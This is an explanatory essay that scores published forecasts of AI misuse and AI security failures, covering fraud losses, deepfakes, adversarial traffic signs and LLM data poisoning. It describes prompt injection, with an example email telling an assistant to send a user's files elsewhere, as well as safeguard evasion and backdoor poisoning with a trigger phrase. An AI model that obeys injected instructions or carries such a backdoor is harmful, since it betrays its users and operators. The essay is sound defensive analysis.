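# Forecasts of AI Misuse and AI Security Failures, and How They Have Fared

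## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is judged

Forecasts of AI misuse predict how people will use artificial intelligence to harm others, for example by breaking into computers, defrauding strangers, swaying elections or building biological weapons. Forecasts of AI security failures predict how attackers will target AI systems themselves, for example by tricking them into leaking data or working against their owners. Researchers, governments and companies have published both kinds since 2018. As of December 2026, some of the dates they named have passed, so we can start checking their forecasts. A fair check requires care over what each forecaster predicted, and some arithmetic.

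### Misuse, and attacks on AI systems

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This excludes accidents and incompetence, so a nurse who trusts a chatbot's wrong dose has not misused it, but a fraudster has if he uses it to write a pensioner a message that appears to come from her bank. They concede that "harmful" is a value judgement, and they keep to cases that most people would recognise as harmful.

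An attack on an AI system is an attempt to make the system fail, leak information or act against its user or operator. Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains text telling the assistant to send her private files elsewhere. If the assistant follows that instruction, the sender has carried out a prompt injection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this attack alongside corrupted databases and tampering during a model's development. It describes prompt injection as particularly hard to stop, because the text comes from outside sources that neither the user nor the developer controls.

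A single crime can involve both AI misuse and an AI security failure. Developers build safeguards into their models to stop them from helping with harmful tasks. A criminal who defeats those safeguards and then has the model write malicious software has both attacked an AI system and misused it. Forecasts of the two still need to be scored separately, because even a rapid rise in fraud complaints is not evidence about prompt injection.

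### From capability to harm

Several steps separate a worrying test result from an injured person. A model has a capability if it can do the task in a test. Use begins when somebody tries it on a real target, and harm occurs when someone gets hurt. Anderljung and Hazell call a similar sequence the Misuse Chain, and they point out that a would-be misuser usually needs things that no AI model supplies. For example, someone with an AI-designed toxin still has to obtain physical ingredients, and a propagandist with a million machine-written posts still needs accounts that look real.

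Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, borrow from the methods of nuclear and aerospace safety to trace such paths. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote their formula, which in slightly fuller words is:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

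A capability forecast can come true while barely changing the chance of harm. In an invented example, a forecaster is 90% sure that models will gain a certain hacking skill by next year, thinks it 50% likely that someone would then use it, and gives such use a 10% chance of hurting anyone. The chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4.5%. If a laboratory shows next year that the skill exists, the capability forecast has come true, but the chance of harm rises only to 5%. A year without victims, in turn, would not show that the capability forecast was wrong, since the skill might exist without anyone having used it.

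Phishing, the sending of fake messages to steal passwords or money, shows how a correct forecast of AI capability can look wrong if it is judged by reported harm. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, note that several studies had shown language models writing effective phishing emails. But after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group saw a slow climb until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably never what held phishers back, though they allow that adoption may have been slow. Later evidence supports that caveat. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it very likely that AI had contributed to the growth in phishing and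 deepfakes across 2024 and 2025.

A rising count of attacks is hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues warn that an increase may reflect attackers' use of AI or simply better detection, and incident records also have gaps. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats model tests, incident statistics and expert assessments as separate kinds of evidence. This seems right even when all three point to growing risk, as they do there.

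Even capability itself is hard to measure precisely with a capability evaluation (a test of what a model can do). Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. For instance, results from hacking tests that let a model read the target's source code carry over poorly to targets whose code the attacker cannot see. Scores can be too high because the test questions were in the model's training data, or too low because the model failed at a point where a human partner would have helped.

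*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the advantage a model gives a determined user over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. A model that recites a public textbook may pass a test but provide almost no uplift. Measuring uplift means comparing how people perform with and without the model. The same paper finds that existing studies, including ones by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have small samples and missing control conditions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites work at the research organisation RAND in which small differences in participants' expertise and resources had large effects on performance. Two laboratories can therefore seem to measure the same risk while assuming quite different attackers.

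Forecasters can place these links far apart, expecting machines to be able to do all human work decades before they actually do it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a survey of AI researchers. In 2023 their median estimate was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.

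### Who forecasts, and by what methods

Academic groups and think tanks publish analyses of what might go wrong and how to prevent it. Government agencies do too, and can draw on classified intelligence, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) combines with industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. AI companies test their own frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and in 2025 twelve of them published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks. The companies know the most about their models but have a stake in the results, and Sarma and colleagues want forecasting bodies to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Specialist groups such as the Forecasting Research Institute collect numerical probabilities from experts and experienced generalist forecasters. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew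 out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, brings together the published evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate members to its advisory panel. Its second edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it misses a year of very fast progress since then.

These bodies use a handful of methods, often several at once.

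- In scenario writing, authors describe plausible futures and work out how harm would arise in each, frequently without attaching a probability. The OECD wrote four for AI progress to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration.
- In intelligence judgement, analysts weigh partial and conflicting information and state a likelihood in standard words. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* tell them to separate judgements that rest on information from judgements that rest only on assumptions.
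- Trend extrapolation extends a measured line into the future. The evaluation group METR, for example, tracks the length of software task that AI systems complete half the time; its estimate for a leading model of late 2025 was nearly five hours, above the existing exponential trend.
- In a forecasting tournament, entrants put probabilities on fixed questions and the organisers score them as the answers come in. People with unusually accurate records in past tournaments are known as superforecasters.
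- A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if some other event happens, such as the chance of a major cyberattack if a model passes a certain test. Sarma and colleagues favour the form, because a bare 20% tells an official little about whether any action would change it.
- A quantitative risk model breaks the path to harm into steps and puts a number on each. Murray and colleagues, at the organisation SaferAI, estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and what a success costs.

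Hard data for those steps are scarce, so the modellers ask experts. They often use a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method with 272 experts from many countries.

### Scoring a forecast

Before anyone can score a forecast, someone must resolve it by ruling on whether the event happened, under criteria fixed in advance. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, includes the question of whether a G20 country will suffer an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion and "widely attributed to an AI cyberattack" before 2025. The sum, place and deadline are precise. The attribution is less precise because it depends on what people believe. If everyone blamed a real AI attack on a faulty update, the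 question would resolve as "no".

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. The score for one forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Because of the squaring, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe.

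In an invented example, two forecasters estimate the chances that, in the next year, a named hospital group will lose patient records through a prompt injection and that a regulator will blame a power cut on AI-assisted hackers. One forecaster gives each event a 10% chance, and the other gives each 60%. The hospital group does lose records this way, but there is no power cut.

| Forecast | Event that happens | Event that does not | Average |
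|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | 0.26 |

The bolder forecaster scores better on these two questions. But someone who answered 50% to both would have scored 0.25 and beaten both forecasters, which suggests that two questions are too few. If the same pair answered ten such questions and one event happened, the order would reverse, with the forecaster who always says 10% scoring 0.09 and the one who always says 60% scoring 0.34.

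In that set of ten, the base rate, the share of such events that happen, is 10%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the expected score of someone who always answers with the correct base rate *b* as *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.09 here. Our cautious forecaster scores exactly 0.09, and a forecaster with real insight ought to do better. Calibration means that events given a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time, and events given 80% happen about 80% of the time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which of the ten events to worry about.

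One outcome cannot refute a probability unless the forecaster said 0% or 100%, because events with a 10% chance still happen one time in ten. But it can support one forecast over another. The loss of the hospital records was six times as probable under the 60% forecast as under the 10% one, while the quiet year on the power grid was 2.25 times as probable under the 10% forecast. Stronger conclusions require a long run of resolved questions, and Sarma and colleagues name the lack of them as a main weakness of forecasting about advanced AI.

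Rare disasters, the events that people who study misuse fear most, make forecasts harder to judge because an average Brier score gives little credit for skill at predicting them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. Answering every question with its base rate scores about 0.149. Perfect foresight on the 5% questions improves that only to 0.125, while perfect foresight on the 50% questions improves it to about 0.024. And if a catastrophe does not happen, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% score almost identically, though the first implies ten times the risk.

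### Words in place of numbers

Intelligence agencies seldom publish percentages. British analysts use a fixed vocabulary, the probability yardstick, and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out its current ranges:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
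| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The gaps between the ranges are deliberate, because a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy, according to Defence Intelligence (2023), the part of the Ministry of Defence that developed the original yardstick in the early 2000s. Analysts separately report how sound the basis for a judgement is, as high, moderate or low confidence, so "unlikely" with low confidence still means 25% to 35%.

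The yardstick lets us roughly score a verbal judgement. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* called fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks "unlikely" to 2027. That judgement would get a Brier score of between 0.06 and 0.12 if no such attack occurs, and between 0.42 and 0.56 if one does.

Most warnings about AI come with no such key. The claim that AI "could significantly increase" cybercrime cannot be proved wrong, because "could" also allows for no increase. Murray and colleagues make this criticism of the word "significantly", and contrast it with a prediction of a tenfold rise in damages, which anyone can check against the next year's losses. The UK government likewise discourages its analysts from writing sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen". AI companies' commitments are vague in the same way. According to *Evaluating Human-AI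 Safety*, OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, and Anthropic to tracking whether its models "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model had met either standard, even with the same test results.

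## The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, and what followed

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) came out in February of that year and is the oldest of the main forecasts. Its 26 authors described how people might use AI to harm others. They covered hacking, fraud, armed robots, surveillance and propaganda because they thought nobody had yet analysed the subject as a whole. Many of them worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, two university institutes that studied threats to humanity's future. Others came from OpenAI, security companies, think tanks and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

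Work on the report began at a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, where specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism split into groups to discuss scenarios and defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and practical. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, who had chaired the workshop, then wrote a draft with colleagues and sent it to the participants. The scenarios came from well-informed people, but had no probabilities attached and no rules for deciding whether they had come true.

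### What the authors committed themselves to

Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years (by early 2023). The limit applied to the technology, so a crime committed in 2024 can still count as a correct forecast. They wrote that their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts". Some might prove technically impossible within five years, and others might never happen even if they were possible. One author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, spoke of "the next five to ten years" in the University of Cambridge's announcement, which would extend the period for judging the scenarios to 2028.

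*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also made bolder forecasts. It predicted that attackers would "soon" use machine learning in real cyberattacks, although it cited no publicly documented case. It expected malicious use to grow along with ordinary use in every plausible future. It also predicted several specific changes in the attacks people face, "absent the development of adequate defenses". That condition makes the prediction hard to refute, because if a threat never appeared, either the forecast was wrong or the defences could have worked.

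### The argument from AI's properties

The predictions rest on six properties that the authors thought relevant to security:

- AI is dual-use. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.
- It is often efficient and scalable. An efficient system, once trained, does a task faster or more cheaply than a person. A scalable one does more of the task when someone adds computing power or makes copies.
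- It can outperform people, as it already did at chess and Go.
- It can give its user anonymity and psychological distance from the victim.
- It spreads quickly. Software and papers are easier to get than hardware, and researchers often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks.
- It has unsolved weaknesses of its own, including data poisoning and adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model misreads them).

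Brundage and colleagues predicted three changes from these. Existing threats would expand, because cheap automation lets more people carry out attacks, lets them attack more often and makes more targets worth attacking. People might also be more willing to attack from a distance. New threats would appear where machines can do what people can't, such as imitating a stranger's voice exactly or steering every drone in a large swarm, and where defenders deploy AI systems that attackers can fool. Finally, the typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute and more likely to exploit the weaknesses of AI systems.

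The step from anonymity to poor attribution looks the weakest. It holds for a killer who sends a robot in his place, but less well for a criminal who rents a model from a company that can monitor his use.

### Scale against quality

The main mechanism concerns a trade-off attackers have always faced between scale and quality. Ordinary phishing messages go out in bulk and nearly all of them fail, but they cost so little to send that a few successes make them profitable. Spear phishing uses messages tailored to one person, often in the name of a friend or colleague. It works much better, but somebody has to choose the target, research them and write a plausible message. Brundage and colleagues argued that automating the research and writing would give attackers both scale and quality, and that an attacker might no longer even need to speak the victim's language.

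A calculation with invented figures shows why this would expose more people to attack. Sending a message is profitable on average only if its chance of success multiplied by the money it brings in when it succeeds is greater than the cost of preparing it. If a handmade message costs $50 and works one time in ten, it is profitable only against people who would lose more than $500. If software makes the message for five cents and it works half as often, the threshold falls to $1, so personalized messages become profitable against almost everyone with a bank account.

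The 2018 report cited one good piece of evidence. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a fully automated system that wrote tweets tailored to a user's known interests, and many recipients clicked the links. This showed that the method could work on one platform, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda's evidence gives reason to doubt that writing was ever a fraudster's main cost.

### Robots, surveillance and the balance with defence

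The physical scenarios start from the spread of cheap robots. Islamic State and Hamas had already carried out attacks with human-piloted drones, and Brundage and colleagues expected autonomy to let one person do more damage from further away. They imagined terrorists repurposing delivery drones and driverless cars, robot swarms coordinating at machine speed, and aiming systems giving novices an expert's skill. In one short story, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb recognises a finance minister and kills her, and investigators can trace the robot only to a cash sale. Brundage and colleagues expected physical attacks to outpace defences in the near term, because protective equipment is expensive and crowds gather in so many places.

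The political scenarios in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* include propaganda and faked videos of leaders, but the most detailed one is about policing. A man called Avinash rants online about corruption, orders materials for a protest sign and buys some smoke bombs. The next day a police officer arrives at his office because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him. According to the report, authoritarian governments already collected data on most of their citizens, but many could not afford to analyse it. AI would remove that limit, much as it would for phishing.

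*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* did not predict whether attackers or defenders would win in the long run. Its authors thought no confident prediction was possible, and they still disagreed with one another about a good deal, but they offered hypotheses about the period from about 2023 onwards. They argued that defence, like attack, can be scaled up, as spam filters had shown. They expected governments and large companies, which have the most to lose, to protect themselves first, making the largest-scale harms the least likely. Small firms, poor states and private individuals would depend on whatever protection was built into the products they used. The authors also thought that protecting people from manipulation would prove much harder than protecting computers from hacking, and they feared a lasting state of "low- to medium-level attacks" that wore away trust.

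### Impersonation and phishing since 2018

The forecast has been most accurate about fraud. In 2018 a company called Lyrebird was preparing to sell imitations of specific people's voices, and Brundage and colleagues called the technology "ripe for potential criminal applications". In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited cases of criminals using cloned voices to pose as a victim's relatives, authorise bank transfers and persuade technical staff to hand over login details. Cloning a voice in real time now requires only consumer hardware, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of threats from generative AI.

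The 2018 report was more tentative about video, suggesting that chatbots might "perhaps eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". In January 2024, eleven months after the report's five-year window closed, fraudsters took $25 million from the engineering firm Arup through a video conference with AI-generated participants, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* recounts. The impersonation closely matches the forecast, but the report also envisaged a chatbot conducting the conversation, and the Arup case is evidence only that AI generated the people on the screen.

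The same passage predicted that chatbots would win people's trust in long conversations. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports FBI findings that romance fraudsters now use AI to script their fake profiles. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said the operations it had shut down included a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026.

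It also contains the clearest case of automated spear phishing. A group whose methods and targets resemble those of Russian state espionage used AI to research its targets, prepare the deception, send the messages and watch for victims. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the process. This is the labour-saving described in the 2018 report, used by a serious attacker eight years later. But Anthropic identified only a little over 20 target organisations, most of them tied to governments, defence or diplomacy. A well-resourced spy service would have found such targets worth the effort even without AI. The case therefore supports the prediction that machines would take over the skilled work, but it doesn't show whether ordinary people now receive spear phishing in bulk.

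Anthropic picked these cases because they were novel or notable, so we can't infer from them how common such misuse is. The company is also not a disinterested source, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of the 2018 report's 26 authors.

### What the loss figures show

The first official American total for AI-related fraud covers 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and it labels 22,364 of them as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. All complaints together came to just over a million, with losses of $20.9 billion. The figure was still in use on 1 December 2026, when Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, quoted it for the consumer site ConsumerAffairs. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives part of the breakdown:

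| Type of crime, 2025 | AI-related losses | All reported losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Business email compromise (fraud through fake or hijacked company email) | over $30 million | $3.0 billion | about 1% |
| All internet crime | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4% |

Fake investments account for 71% of AI-related losses. Calls that use a cloned voice to impersonate a relative in trouble get much of the publicity, but according to PPC Land they cost victims a little over $5 million, less than 1% of the total.

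These numbers are probably too low. The FBI warns that they may understate AI's role, since victims often can't tell that a voice or a picture is synthetic. The gap between $632 million and $8.6 billion could also arise if most investment fraudsters used no AI, so iTnews is wrong to infer from it that most victims fail to recognise AI. People may also blame AI for scams that a persuasive human carried out, which would inflate the numbers.

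The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment fraud causes large losses with or without AI, about $118,500 per complaint, and it accounts for most of the AI-related losses. The mix of crimes could explain the whole difference, so these figures don't establish that AI makes fraud more effective, as the 2018 report predicted it would.

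AI's effect is hard to isolate from total losses. Losses reported to the FBI grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of 2022. Growth has since been slower, at 21% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. Even if none of the AI-related losses in 2025 would have happened without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of that year's $4.3 billion increase.

The biggest type of fraud, cryptocurrency investment scams, is also the hardest to reconcile with the 2018 argument. These scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, eight times the AI-related total. The FBI attributes them largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force victims of human trafficking to do the work. The scams combine scale with patient, personal attention to each target, which Brundage and colleagues expected automation to make possible. The gangs may well use AI too,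 but their success with forced labour shows that automation was not the only way to achieve both.

The prediction that people would be harder to protect than computers looks better. Fraud made up 85% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, while ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until someone pays, accounted for $32 million. This comparison somewhat overstates the support for the prediction, because the ransomware figure usually omits lost business and repairs, and some victims report no loss at all. Private individuals have suffered too, as the report warned. Older adults lost $352 million of the AI-related total, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. That is 39%, close to the 37% of all reported losses borne by people over 60, so AI does not yet seem to have shifted fraud towards the old.

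### Drones and surveillance since 2018

Drone attacks are a poor test of the report's physical scenarios unless someone can establish what the software did. Terrorists were already flying armed drones by remote control before the report was published, so another piloted attack would prove nothing about AI. Evidence of interest in autonomy is easier to find, although none of the following cases was a terrorist attack by an autonomous machine. The espionage group that Anthropic described stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. Anthropic also reports attempts to use Claude to develop conventional weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) says these included attempts to develop weapons software, and links the misuse cases as a whole to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

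The surveillance forecast has firmer support. The operations that Anthropic disrupted included systems built to identify and monitor dissidents, the kind of use described in the story of Avinash, and the actors in its case studies include commercial spyware vendors. A company's record of banned accounts can't show how many people such systems watched, or whether anyone lost their liberty as a result. The 2018 report also acknowledged that some of its scenarios were already happening in a limited form, and China was by then exploring a "social credit score", so the report deserves less credit for foreseeing AI surveillance than for foreseeing the cloned voice.

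### Scoring the scenarios

The ratings below are as of December 2026 and cover a selection of the scenarios and predictions. "Partly" means that the kind of misuse described in 2018 has appeared, but an important element of the description is missing or unproven.

| What the authors described in 2018 | Rating | Date and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals impersonate people with synthetic voices | Came true | By February 2026: documented frauds in Bengio and colleagues; losses of over $5 million from fake family emergencies in 2025 |
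| An impostor appears as someone else in a video call | Came true | January 2024: the $25 million Arup fraud |
| AI automates tailored phishing | Came true | December 2025 to August 2026: the espionage case from Anthropic |
| Tailored phishing reaches victims in bulk | Cannot tell | Complaint counts do not separate tailored messages from generic ones |
| Chatbots win victims' trust in long conversations | Partly | 2025: AI scripts for romance fraud, though people may still do much of the talking |
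| A ransomware epidemic makes tens of millions of people pay | Not seen | 2025: the FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints |
| Terrorists attack with autonomous robots or swarms | Cannot tell | By September 2026: attempts to develop weapons software, which do not establish an attack |
| States use AI surveillance to suppress dissent | Partly | December 2025 to August 2026: systems to monitor dissidents, of unknown reach |

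The failed forecast of a ransomware epidemic comes from one of the report's illustrative short stories, so it should not count for much. The three clear successes all involve deception, and in each, AI replaced a human skill in an existing crime. They are a better fit for the prediction that familiar threats would expand than for the idea that wholly new ones would appear.

The prediction that attacks would become harder to attribute has had mixed results. Anthropic finds that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, since lone individuals can now run campaigns that once needed many skilled operators. This supports the 2018 report's conclusion, but for a different reason than the one the report gave, which was the attacker's physical absence. Yet Anthropic linked the espionage group to a known Russian actor and could describe its working methods in detail,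 partly because the group had used Anthropic's own model.

### What the authors missed or barely treated

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* mentions biological weapons only as a comparison. It cites biotechnology as another dual-use field and recommends that field's debates over risky research as a model for AI. It gives no scenario in which AI helps someone make a pathogen, although the workshop's participants included a member of the Organization for Global Biorisk Reduction. By 2025 several companies were releasing models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop such weapons (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The report's five-year limit may excuse its omission of a risk that later became one of the field's chief worries.

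The report's treatment of sexual deepfakes is harder to excuse, because they already existed. Late in 2017, while the report was being written, Reddit users began posting pornographic videos with other people's faces swapped in. Brundage and colleagues discussed this in one passage, as an early sign that video would stop being trustworthy and as an example of how websites can slow the spread of a technique. They did not discuss the harm to the women in the videos, and none of their scenarios covers it. Such imagery has since become more common and disproportionately affects women and girls, according to PR Newswire, which cites a study finding that 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialised in simulating the undressing of women. Bengio and colleagues add that criminals use AI-generated content to blackmail people for money, secrets or real nude images. The report drew on a workshop of specialists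 in weapons, hacking and terrorism, who were perhaps badly placed to foresee that one of the most widespread abuses would be so personal and need so little skill.

Brundage and colleagues also did not foresee that criminals would use general-purpose chatbots as tools. In their scenarios, chatbots talk to victims, and attackers build or adapt a separate system for each task. In one scenario, the attackers hire a freelancer to write the malicious code. Since then, spies, thieves, propagandists and would-be weapon makers have all used the same commercial model. Brundage and colleagues came closest to anticipating this in their conclusion, where they imagined powerful systems with a "just add your own goals" property, but they placed these in the longer term.

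"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" was more perceptive about how companies might control an AI product. An appendix discusses "central access licensing", in which customers use an AI system remotely while its owner keeps the code, limits the rate of use and forbids malicious purposes. It also warns that outsiders might copy a model's abilities by querying it repeatedly. Anthropic now controls access to Claude in this way, and The Next Web reports that the company accuses Chinese laboratories of that kind of copying. In several of the cases Anthropic investigated, criminals got around the controls more simply, by stealing the access keys of paying customers.

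## Forecasts of attacks on AI systems themselves

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage and colleagues predicted that attacks on the weaknesses of AI systems would become more common, because those weaknesses had no known fix and people were starting to use the systems everywhere. They described three such attacks: altering an input so that a model misreads it, tampering with the data from which a model learns, and copying a model by sending it inputs and studying the outputs. Security specialists now rank prompt injection, which the report does not mention, above all three.

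### Adversarial examples and the stop sign

An image classifier turns the numbers that make up a picture into a score for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. Someone who knows the model's parameters can calculate how its error would change if any given pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Together, these sensitivities form the gradient, which an attacker can use to find the tiny changes across many pixels that will increase the error most. The resulting picture can look normal to a person but get the wrong label. In the standard version of the problem, the attacker looks for the change *δ* to an input *x* that maximizes the model's error *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), where *y* is the correct label and the size of *δ* must stay below a limit *ε*. An attacker who can't see the parameters can work out the change on a different model and hope that it also fools the target.

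In their 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues gave the example of a stop sign with a few altered pixels, which a self-driving car might misread. They added that machines running identical software would all make the same mistake, so one attack could cause many failures at once.

Sceptics answered within months. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), co-written by the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow, points out that a vandal could knock the sign over or put a bag on it. That takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down. Goodfellow and his co-authors also looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need their changes to be imperceptible, but found no compelling example. Well over fifty recent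 papers on defences had nevertheless assumed that attackers could make only small changes.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful use of altered signs against a commercial system. The signs consistently fooled the car's sign reader in real driving conditions. In later tests on more cars, attacks were much less successful. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on four car models from popular American-market brands, using stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars' cameras. Only 2 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack and car had any effect, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

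Much of the gap may arise because many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, a feature the original papers had not considered. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to prevent detection at every moment when the system might register it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sticker works 90% of the time at each of 20 independent moments. It then hides the sign for the whole approach with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the system to detect a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. A fake sign that works only 10% of the time at each of those moments succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

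Wang and colleagues' road tests covered only hidden signs, so they don't show that cars are safe from fake ones. The two combinations that worked did so every time. Such attacks therefore seem possible against some cars, but nobody can assume that an attack that works on one model will work on another.

### Do real attackers bother?

None of these tests shows whether criminals use adversarial examples. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by such examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning software detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined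 a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades and still worked.

Their explanation is that attackers pick whichever method achieves the goal with the least money and effort, and calculating gradients is rarely that method. A model is also only one part of a product. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and it doesn't give spammers an instant verdict they could learn from. Academic papers usually measure the effort an attack takes by the number of times the attacker has to query the model, which leaves out human labour. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the first- and third-placed teams both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first.

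One of the co-authors, Hyrum Anderson, had also co-written the 2018 report, which cited his experiments on evading malware detectors. In 2022 he and his colleagues argued that "actual attackers use simple tactics" and that security practitioners had therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial machine learning.

Whether the forecast was correct depends on what counts as an adversarial example. If the term covers any input altered to fool a model, such attacks have been common since well before 2018. Spammers turned their advertisements into images to get past text filters, and pirates cropped or re-filmed sports broadcasts to escape copyright detection. By that definition, the forecast was correct but described something already happening. If the term covers only subtle, calculated changes, such as those that make a model misread a stop sign, evidence of real use is very hard to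 find.

Gradient-based attacks may also be hard to find because a company whose detector misses a malicious file seldom learns how the attacker designed the file. Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)". In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated their point for software that watches networks for intruders, where an outsider can neither see the model's gradients nor test inputs freely. That paper relies on the earlier finding and did not run a new search, so it adds little evidence.

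### Data poisoning

A poisoner attacks a model by planting material in its training data. The aim may be to damage the model generally or to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears and then does what the attacker wants. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the phrase. The 2018 report listed both aims among its scenarios, with consumer products as the target.

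Language models learn largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. Until 2025, researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption they would take more poisoned documents to attack, and the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, disproved that assumption for the models they tested. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They used a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when it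 was given a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

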